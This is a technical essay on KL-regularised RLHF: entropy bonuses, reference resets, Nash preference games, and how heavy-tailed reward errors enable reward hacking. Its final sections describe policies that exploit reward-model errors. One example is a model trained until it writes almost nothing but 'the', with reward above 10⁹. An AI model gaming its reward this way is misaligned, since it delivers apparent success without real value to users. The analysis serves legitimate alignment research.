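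Training needs neither F nor π_G, because the developer can subtract each reference's log ratio at every token. Sampling answers from π_G is harder, because F is a sum over whole answers. Combining the references' next-token probabilities and rescaling at each step gives a different distribution from π_G. For example, if answer A begins with one token and answers B and C both begin with another, this shortcut gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.26, 0.42, 0.32) instead of (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), because it ignores how much the references will disagree after the first token.

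### An entropy bonus flattens the reference

Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus η · H(π) to keep the policy's answers varied. On a finite set of N answers, the KL divergence from π to the uniform distribution is log N − H(π). An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, up to a constant, as *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) points out. Together with the usual penalty, it gives

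π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)) / Z

This is the optimum without the bonus, raised to the power β/(β+η) and rescaled. The bonus therefore acts like a higher sampling temperature for whole answers, making their probabilities more even without changing their order. With β = η = 1, the bonus changes the optimal policy from (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) to (0.37, 0.36, 0.27). If β is zero, the reference drops out and the optimal policy is exp(r(y)/η) / Z, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives.

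Xiao and colleagues got unreadable text from an entropy bonus alone, and even a small bonus added to a KL penalty can make the optimal policy produce mostly meaningless text. Suppose a reference spreads 99% of its probability evenly over 10²⁰ fluent answers and 1% evenly over 10¹¹³ meaningless ones, and all the answers have the same reward. At the optimum, the share of meaningless text is about 8% when the bonus coefficient η is a hundredth of the KL coefficient β, and over 99% when η is a twentieth of β. However, training that starts from a fluent model may never get near this optimum.

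Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, tested a temporary entropy bonus in three 1,000-step GRPO runs of Qwen3-8B. One run added the bonus to the loss, another added it to the reward, and the third had no bonus. The bonus had a coefficient of 0.01 and lasted for the first 500 steps. Both versions raised entropy, but neither improved the final accuracy, and after the bonus ended, both runs returned to the course of the third. The formula gives no reason to expect a lasting gain, since removing the bonus restores the old optimum. A permanent or more selective bonus could still help.

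*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025), an NVIDIA report on long reasoning runs, compares an adaptive entropy bonus, a small KL penalty, and looser limits on raising the probability of unlikely tokens. All three slowed the loss of entropy. The researchers kept the KL penalty and the looser limits because the bonus required a carefully chosen target entropy.

### A penalty towards the previous policy

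A penalty towards the latest policy controls the size of each step. Let β be the coefficient towards the initial model π_0, and γ the one towards the latest policy π_t. The best next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_0(y)^(β/(β+γ)) · π_t(y)^(γ/(β+γ)) · exp(r(y)/(β+γ)) / Z

If π_t is the initial model tilted by exp(s · r(y)), the next policy has the same form with

new s = (γ · s + 1) / (β + γ)

The tilt s converges to the standard optimum, 1/β, and γ affects only how fast it gets there, because each step multiplies the remaining gap by γ/(β+γ). With β = γ = 1, the gap halves each time, so s is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Distortions shrink at the same rate. For example, if imperfect training has made the odds between two equally good answers more lopsided than in the initial model, further exact steps move them back towards their original value.

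PPO usually limits step size with clipping and distance from the initial model with a separate KL penalty. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that this confines each update to policies close to both the initial model and the latest policy, and that this overlap shrinks as training moves away from the initial model. They propose a single objective with two KL penalties, weighted αβ towards the initial model and (1 − α)β towards the latest policy.

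By the argument above, only αβ determines where exact steps would converge. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values from He and colleagues' ablations, this product is 0.005. (Their method also rescales rewards by the standard deviation in each batch, which shifts the value.) Part of any benefit may therefore come from a much weaker lasting penalty. An answer with zero probability in the initial model has zero probability in every later policy, although He and colleagues describe the method as exploring beyond the reference's support. Rare answers can benefit, because the latest policy may produce them more often than the initial model did.

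Their algorithm, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), avoids the usual reinforcement learning update. It samples answers from the latest policy and trains the model to imitate them with weights

(π_0(y) / π_t(y))^α · exp(A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the answer's reward minus the average for its prompt. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the initial model to give an answer, the first factor is 0.79 at α = 0.1. The researchers limit the product of the two factors to prevent a few answers from dominating.

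On three tasks with Qwen2-7B, DAR's answers beat the initial model's 92% of the time on average, compared with 85% for GRPO. Most of the gap came from summarisation, at 98% against 83%, while the two nearly tied on harmlessness. He and colleagues also report that DAR achieves more reward for a given KL, but they measure DAR's KL as the mixture of the two divergences. When steps are small, this mixture is only about α times the divergence from the initial model, so the comparison favours DAR.

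At α = 0, nothing keeps the policy close to the initial model. The answers became unnecessarily long, and 8% had no end-of-sequence token.

### Resetting the reference

A reference reset also removes the tie to the initial model, but less often. The developer trains for a while, makes the current policy the new reference and carries on. If the first round reaches its optimum exactly, the second round tilts an already tilted distribution, and the exponents add up. After k exact rounds at the same β,

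π_k(y) = π_0(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) / Z

This is the optimum of a single round at β/k. If the coefficients differ between rounds, their reciprocals add, so a round at β = 1 followed by a round at β = 0.5 has the same optimum as one round at β = 1/3.

The table shows the three answers over exact rounds. In the middle column, the penalties towards the initial model and the previous policy each have a coefficient of 1. The last column has only the penalty towards the previous policy, so the reference is reset every round.

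| Rounds | Both penalties | Resets at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.56, 0.33, 0.11) | (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.36, 0.15) | (0.13, 0.35, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.38, 0.18) | (0.03, 0.19, 0.78) |
| 4 | (0.42, 0.38, 0.20) | (0.004, 0.084, 0.912) |
| Limit | (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) | (0, 0, 1) |

Four rounds of training at β = 1, with the reference reset between rounds, give the same policy as one round at β = 0.25, and further rounds keep moving the policy toward always answering C. A developer who tracks only the KL from the current reference could miss this, because that KL is just 0.25, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.07 nats in the four rounds, while the final policy is 2.54 nats from the initial model.

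*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference to slow changes in the policy. Its method rewards shorter reasoning, which can teach a model to stop early and forget how to reason if the policy changes too fast. The method therefore penalises distance from a recent copy of the policy and refreshes that copy at regular intervals. According to the formula, this penalty does not limit the total change.

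Resetting the reference to the exact optimum never erases the initial model's preferences, because equally good answers keep their original odds in every round. With imperfect training, a reset can make a distortion permanent. If gradient ascent has moved the odds between two correct answers from 5:1 to 19:1, as it did earlier for B and C, a fixed reference still pulls them back towards 5:1, but after a reset 19:1 is the new optimum.

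### Testing the equivalence

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the prediction on tasks small enough to measure the policy directly. At each point, Qwen3.5-9B chose either the next safety test from seven valid options or the next step in checking a physics solution from four. They trained it for eight rounds at β = 0.375, refreshed the reference between rounds and drew 4,096 samples from every starting point.

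To find the effective β, they used a relation between two tilted versions of the same reference. The KL divergences in the two directions add up to the difference in 1/β times the difference in expected reward. For the first two resets in the table, the sum is 1 × (1.385 − 0.811) = 0.574. Z cancels, so measured probabilities and rewards are enough.

After k rounds, the effective β was about 3.0 times β/k on one task and 3.5 times on the other. Eight rounds on the first task were therefore equivalent to one exact round at a β of about 0.14, whereas β/k is 0.047. When Song and Zhu repeated the first task with other coefficients, the ratio of the effective β to β/k was close to 1 for β of 1.5 or more. They attribute the discrepancy at smaller β to rounds that ended before the policy reached its optimum, which is plausible because a smaller β puts the optimum further away.

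Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that equal targets need not mean equally good models. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a second one, trained on its preferences, supplied the training reward. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, while another used β = 0.06 and kept the initial reference. After 1,200 steps, or six rounds, the formula gives the first run an effective β of 0.05, close to the second run's.

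The two runs scored about the same on the training reward, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. If both had reached the same optimum, their true rewards would have matched, so at least one run had not reached it. The next table shows the percentage of each trained model's summaries that the large reward model scored higher than those in the dataset.

| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
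|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Ackermann and colleagues think resets lead training to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Gradient descent tends to move towards such optima once the reward has levelled off. In their runs, the gradient jumped after each reset and shrank later in the round. As it shrank, the policy became less sensitive to changes in its weights, and the training reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers. The next round could then start where the reward was more reliable. This would also explain why resets did little for DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

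The same paper also tested lowering β to β/k in round k while keeping the initial reference. By the formula, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting the reference every round. It beat a constant β but did worse than resets, so the benefit of resets probably comes partly from starting with a stronger penalty and partly from moving the reference.

The explanation is less secure. The proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which fits text well, and the measurements during training are only correlations. The benefit also did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% on three sizes of Qwen2.5, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, did best at all three sizes. These results support the idea that flat optima help,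 but suggest that resets are an unreliable way to reach them.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

ProRL, the long training runs that featured in the pass@k dispute, made reference resets popular for reasoning models. According to Ackermann and colleagues, its developers introduced resets because the KL penalty eventually overwhelmed the reward. Liu, Diao and colleagues, who give the same reason, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and, from the third run, instruction following. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients.

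Near the end of the first run, scores on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training resumed with the same settings and the scores improved again. By the end of training, average accuracy had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles, although some of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

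The change in the optimum cannot explain this recovery. With a coefficient of 0.0001 and a reward of 0 or 1, one exact round would already raise the log odds of success by 10,000, and a second would add another 10,000 with no visible effect on the answers. The exact penalty should not have been large either. To cancel one unit of reward, the policy would have to be 10,000 nats from the reference, or more than one nat per token in an 8,000-token answer. However, sampled estimates of the penalty can be much larger than its true value, and a reset brings them back to zero.

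Resetting the optimiser state may have contributed as much as replacing the reference, since the researchers always did the two together. In most of the later runs, they also changed the data, the reward, the number of sampled answers or the length limit.

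## Preference games: a unique equilibrium without a formula

Every objective so far gives each answer its own reward, but some preferences can't be represented this way. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Such a cycle can arise even if every person is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three raters. One ranks the answers C > A > B, another B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

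A reward model fitted to cyclic preferences depends on which pairs raters compared. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose raters always prefer the winning move. If they compare all pairs equally often, the three fitted rewards are equal. If both moves in each pair come from a reference policy that plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, the Bradley-Terry fit gives rock 0, paper 0.91 and scissors −0.91. Paper gets the highest reward because it is mostly compared with rock, which it beats. The fitted model then predicts that paper beats scissors 86% of the time, although scissors always wins. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence on the data appears whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly. Instead of a reward model, they train a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the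 first.

### Playing against another policy

A preference model can't score an answer without something to compare it with, so training becomes a game between two policies. Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′, with ties worth one half. Munos and colleagues write τ for the KL coefficient and define the first player's payoff as

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

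The second player receives one minus this amount, so each player's payoff falls as its own policy moves away from the reference and rises as the other player's policy does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy.

Against a fixed opponent π′, the first player faces the standard objective with P(y beats π′) as the reward, and the best response is the usual tilted distribution. IPO stops at this point, because its opponent μ never changes. In the game the opponent also plays a best response, so when both players use the same policy it must satisfy

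π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π) / τ) / Z

The policy now appears on both sides of the equation, since P(y beats π) is an average over π's own answers. The equation has no general closed-form solution. Its solutions are a version of the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to describe people who choose better options more often, but not always.

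For rock-paper-scissors with a reference of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), repeated substitution at τ = 1 converges to about (0.58, 0.25, 0.17). Counting a tie as half a win, rock wins 46% of the time against this policy, paper 71% and scissors 33%. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(0.46), exp(0.71) and exp(0.33) and rescaling gives the same policy.

| τ | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
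| Limit at infinity | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Limit at zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The equilibrium differs from the tilted distribution even when preferences fit a reward. In the running example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and a reference of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the equilibrium at τ = 1 is (0.64, 0.29, 0.07). No value of β makes the tilted distribution equal to this, because equal gaps in reward don't produce equal gaps in the probability of winning.

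Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided population better. In one of their examples, the combined preferences of three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle over three answers. Maximising a fitted reward without a KL penalty puts all the probability on one answer, and a slight shift in group sizes moves it all to another. The equilibrium gives each answer a probability of about a third before and after the shift. With a KL penalty, the reward-based policy would not switch suddenly either, so the contrast is weaker in ordinary training.

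### Why there is only one equilibrium

An equilibrium exists by the minimax theorem, because the payoff is concave in the first policy and convex in the second. To see that it is unique, suppose that π and ν both solve the equation above. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

τ · log(π(y) / ν(y)) = P(y beats π) − P(y beats ν) + constant

Now average both sides under π and subtract the average under ν. The constant cancels, leaving

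τ · [KL(π ‖ ν) + KL(ν ‖ π)] = P(π beats π) − P(π beats ν) − P(ν beats π) + P(ν beats ν)

The first and last terms on the right are each one half, and the middle two add up to −1, so the right side is zero. Both divergences are therefore zero, and the policies are equal. Munos and colleagues' proof extends this to equilibria in which the players might use different policies, and it holds for any preferences and any positive τ.

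The reference doesn't need full support for this argument. Every best response has exactly the reference's support, so the divergences between two equilibria are finite. With full support, the equilibrium also gives every answer a positive probability, which provides some protection against exploitation. Suppose the reference in rock-paper-scissors never plays scissors. As τ approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches always playing paper, which scissors would beat every time. The equilibrium doesn't reflect this weakness because an opponent that played scissors would incur an infinite penalty.

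Learning the equilibrium from a fixed dataset requires more than support. For Bradley-Terry preferences, χPO's guarantee requires good coverage only of the policy it has to match. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that no method can have such a guarantee for general preferences. The proof constructs two games in which the reference covers an unbeatable policy well, yet every learner stays a fixed distance from equilibrium in at least one of them, however many comparisons it has. A learner can't tell that a policy is unbeatable without knowing how that policy fares against answers missing from the data. An iterative version of χPO succeeds if the reference covers a nearly best reply to every policy.

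### Nash-MD

The obvious algorithm, which repeatedly computes a best response and makes it the next opponent, can fail to reach the unique equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, it converges at τ = 1 but cycles at τ = 0.1. Starting from the reference at τ = 0.1, the first best response plays paper 70% of the time, the second plays scissors 67% of the time, and the third plays rock 77% of the time.

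Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, takes smaller steps against a milder opponent. With step size η, each update has two parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Tilt the mixture by its own win probabilities: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix)).

This has the same form as the optimum with one penalty towards the initial model and another towards the latest policy, where 1/η is the sum of the two coefficients. The opponent, however, is the mixture and not the latest policy. Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

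KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

where π* is the equilibrium. If the step size shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This guarantees a divergence below 0.01 nats after about 800 updates at τ = 1, and after about 80,000 at τ = 0.1. The bound can be very loose: in the example at τ = 1, a single update from the reference gives (0.60, 0.24, 0.16), already within 0.001 nats of the equilibrium.

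The guarantee covers the final policy. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and computing that average would mean storing many copies of a large model. The bound also doesn't depend on how small the reference probabilities are. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends the game to whole conversations, but the convergence speed proved for its method worsens as the smallest positive reference probability falls, and in a language model that probability is extremely small.

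The language-model version samples one answer from the current policy and one from a mixture of that policy and the reference, then follows the gradient of the regularised preference. It mixes the two models one token at a time, so the opponent differs from the one in the theorem, and it keeps the mixing weight fixed. The weight ranges from 0, where the opponent is the current policy, to 1, where it is the reference. Munos and colleagues tested several weights on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as judge.

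| Weight on the reference | Judge preferred it to ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

Munos and colleagues caution that the ordinary method (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback) used a separately trained reward model, so the comparison also reflects the quality of the two models. The experiment provides little evidence about cycles, because the judge's preferences form cycles among only four of the 14 policies compared, by margins of at most 1.2 percentage points. The gains probably come more from the choice of opponent than from any ability to handle cyclic preferences.

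### Later methods

With a real network, the payoff is no longer concave in the quantities that training adjusts. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study self-play under this condition. They show that its sampled updates match those of an online version of IPO, apart from scaling and clipping. Their convergence proof requires

β · m ≥ G²

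where β is the KL coefficient, G limits how fast the policy changes with the weights, and m measures how reliably a large gradient accompanies a policy that is far from optimal. A weak penalty can therefore leave training unstable even though the equilibrium is unique at every positive β. The difficulty is that the opponent moves with every update. Adding a second penalty, towards an earlier version of the policy, removes the condition. The practical method, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past weights as that earlier version, and Tiapkin and colleagues report competitive results on synthetic games and language models.

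*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) approaches the same equilibrium with extragradient updates, which take a trial step and then use the gradient found there for the actual step. Nash-MD's mixture of policy and reference is a reasonable opponent because, at equilibrium, the best reply to a policy is the policy itself. If the preference model may be wrong, the most damaging opponent is a different policy, so *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the mixture with a second trained network. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the regularised game to diffusion models.

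### When the players' interests are not opposed

The uniqueness proof relies on the terms linking the two players cancelling out. In Juneja and colleagues' game between a generator that inserts errors and a detector, however, the payoffs don't add up to a constant.

| Step and label | Generator's payoff | Detector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong, caught | 0 | +1 |
| Correct, accepted | −1 | +1 |
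| Correct, rejected | −1 | −1 |

Each player has an entropy bonus as well as a KL penalty. Juneja and colleagues infer from a full-support reference that the generator has a unique full-support solution. This is correct when the detector, whose labels determine the generator's rewards, is fixed. They also argue that the game is strongly monotone, and therefore has a single equilibrium, because each player's objective is strongly concave in its own policy. But strong concavity in each player's own policy does not in general make the game strongly monotone.

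A small coordination game shows this. Two players each choose left or right, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both references are (0.5, 0.5). If the opponent plays left with probability q, the unique best response is to play left with probability σ((2q − 1)/τ). At τ = 1 the only equilibrium is an even split. At τ = 0.25 there are three equilibria, in which both players choose left with probability 0.98, 0.50 or 0.02. The two extra equilibria appear once τ falls below 0.5, even though each reference and each equilibrium has full support and each best response is unique.

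*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) shows that the equilibrium of any finite game with N players is unique if every player's coefficient exceeds δ · (N − 1), where δ is the most that one opponent's change of action can alter the payoff of any action. The paper states this condition for entropy bonuses, but it also applies to a KL penalty towards a full-support reference, which differs only by adding a fixed amount to each action's payoff and so leaves δ unchanged. In the coordination game, the condition requires τ above 1, twice what is necessary.

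Below such a threshold, the outcome can depend on how the coefficients have changed over time. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) describes a coordination game in which the first player starts at an equilibrium where it chooses its first action 5% of the time. Raising that player's coefficient until only one equilibrium remains, then returning it to its original value, leaves the player choosing that action 99.7% of the time. Small positive coefficients can also increase the number of equilibria. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) finds games with one Nash equilibrium that acquire several regularised ones as the coefficients rise from zero.

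The generator-detector game avoids this problem because of its payoffs. On wrong steps, the detector's payoff is one minus twice the generator's. On correct steps, the generator gets −1 whatever the detector does. Doubling the generator's payoff and its coefficients leaves its best responses unchanged and makes the two players' interests exactly opposed wherever the detector can affect the generator's payoff. The linking terms then cancel as before. If the policies are unrestricted, so that the detector can treat each step separately, the equilibrium is unique for any positive coefficients. Rewarding the generator for correct steps that the detector accepts would add a shared interest, and the equilibrium might then no longer be unique.

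Juneja and colleagues' proof of fast convergence has another gap, because it concerns updates to network weights, but the concavity holds only for policies. They acknowledge this in a footnote and don't claim that training finds the equilibrium.

In their experiments, both players started from Llama 3.1 8B, and the trained detector guided four other models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier trained detector, although a plain average of the scores in their table gives about 2.3. In a test with one of the four models, removing the entropy bonus lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9%, and replacing the optimiser designed for games with an ordinary one lowered it to 79.2%. Both features seem to help training, but every run kept the KL penalty, so the results don't show how much it contributes.

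## Reward errors with heavy tails

The tilted distribution exists only if the partition function Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is finite. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, so whether it is finite depends on the tail of the reward, meaning how quickly very high rewards become rare under that policy.

### Three rewards for repeating a word

Suppose a reference policy answers a prompt by writing the word "the" k times with probability 2^(−k), for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Answers have no length limit, and each has positive probability, so the reference has full support.

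A bounded reward always gives a finite Z. If the reward is k, capped at 10, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(10/β), and so is its average, Z. At β = 1, Z is about 99.

If the reward is k without a maximum, it has an exponential tail: each extra unit of reward is half as likely as the last. Then

Z = q + q² + q³ + …, where q = exp(1/β) / 2

This sum is finite only if q is below 1, which requires β above 1/log 2, or about 1.44. The optimal policy repeats the word 5.7 times on average at β = 2 and 38 times at β = 1.5, compared with twice under the reference. There is no optimal policy when β is 1/log 2 or less.

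If the reward is k², Z is infinite at every β, because the terms of the sum are exp(k²/β − 0.693k) and k² eventually outgrows any multiple of k. At β = 100, the first 50 terms add up to about 1.07 and appear to have converged, but the hundredth term is about 2 × 10¹³. Sampling would not reveal the divergence in practice, because the reference writes 50 or more repetitions about once in 6 × 10¹⁴ answers.

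When Z is infinite, the objective has no maximum. A policy that tilts only the answers with reward at most t and assigns the others zero probability has an objective value of β times the logarithm of the tilted answers' contribution to Z. This value grows without limit as t rises.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c. The reward k² is heavy-tailed, and any heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every β. (A chi-squared penalty would still have an optimum for k², because its linear tilt needs only a finite variance.)

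### High reward at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn any amount of reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their construction raises the total probability of all answers with reward above a threshold t from its reference value p to c/t, where c is a constant. The proportions among these answers stay the same, as do the proportions among the rest. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the answers now earns at least t. The KL is approximately

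(c/t) · log((c/t) / p)

When the tail is heavy, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so this KL term approaches zero as t increases. The values for the reward k² and c = 100 are as follows.

| Threshold t | Repetitions needed | Share of extreme answers | KL in nats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | | | 0 | 6 |
| 10⁴ | over 100 | 1% | 0.64 | 110 |
| 10⁶ | over 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.068 | 106 |
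| 10⁸ | over 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0069 | 106 |

With the reward k, log(1/p) is proportional to t, and the cost of the same construction approaches 69 nats instead of zero.

If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy is no more useful than the reference, because almost all of its answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the proof from whole answers to policies that choose tokens, using the fact that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

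The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL would more likely both grow. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, like the one Ziegler and colleagues enforced by adjusting β. A policy can then earn more reward by making its rare hacked answers more extreme, but it must reduce KL elsewhere, either by hacking less often or by writing worse ordinary answers. Once hacking earns most of the reward, worse ordinary answers lower its total reward less.

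They produced the effect artificially with PPO. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the score from an ordinary reward model plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times "the" appeared, while the software adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but contained "the" unusually often. Later the model wrote little else, and its reward exceeded 10⁹. The researchers point out that clipping the reward would have prevented this. But clipping can be a drawback where extreme outcomes matter, since a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would not learn to distinguish very large gains or losses from more moderate ones.

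### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. Write the reward as r = v + e, where v is the answer's true value and e is the error. The tilting factor then splits in two:

exp(r/β) = exp(v/β) · exp(e/β)

If v and e are independent under the reference, the tilt acts on each separately, so the optimal policy's true values have the same distribution as if the reward contained no error. As β approaches zero, their average rises to the highest value available, or without limit if the values have no upper bound. This argument holds only if Z is finite at every β, which is true for normally distributed values and errors but not for exponential tails.

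Even harmless errors use up KL. If the true value v and the error e are both standard normal and β = 0.5, the optimal policy has an average true value of 2, an average measured reward of 4 and a KL of 4 nats. A perfect reward would give an average true value of 2.83 at the same KL.

Tails also matter without KL regularisation. Suppose a developer discards every answer whose measured reward is below a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail compared with the true values, the average true value of the remaining answers returns to the reference policy's average. If the errors' tail is light enough and the true values have no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

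They also simulated best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With normal errors, the true value rose steadily up to n = 65,536. With most of the heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the measured reward grows slowly under best-of-n for a broad class of heavy tails, roughly as a power of log n. For the reward k², the best of 1,000 answers typically scores around 100. Best-of-n therefore avoids the unlimited rewards of Kwa and colleagues' construction, but the simulation shows that it can still select for errors.

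Independence is a strong assumption that appears to fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors have light tails and average zero at every true value, but selecting for high measured reward still doesn't produce high true value. True values are standard normal. The errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre answers, whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. A measured reward above 10 nearly always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error, because true values above 10 are far rarer than such errors. Raising the threshold further can't lift the average true value much above 1. The tilted distribution has the same problem at small β.

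### What real reward models look like

To find out whether real rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also generated 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens with Llama 2 7B-chat and scored these with Starling. The Pythia model's rewards were approximately normal, and so were Starling's rewards on Llama's text. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

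Samples of this size say little about answers rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for high-reward sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens. The best sequence had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL of

0.01 · (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats

and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. That is 0.002 of reward per nat, so at any β above 0.002 the penalty outweighs the gain. Keeping only the best of every 1.7 million or so ordinary answers would cost the same KL and earn far more.

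These tests are reassuring about two reward models from 2023 or earlier, but they measured the whole reward rather than its error, and the search covered a tiny part of possible sequences.

A more basic objection to applying the theorem is that a model with a length limit has finitely many answers, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues reply that a reward counts as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches high enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. The repeated-word example supports this reply. With a limit of 1,000 repetitions, the reward k² has a unique optimal policy at β = 100, but that policy practically always writes "the" 1,000 times.

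### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of reward hacking predate this theory. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised each policy against one of these smaller models and tracked its score under the gold model.

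The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)
- best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

According to these formulas, reinforcement learning loses its entire gain once the KL reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak, and best-of-n once it reaches 4 times. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance.

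The same shape appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

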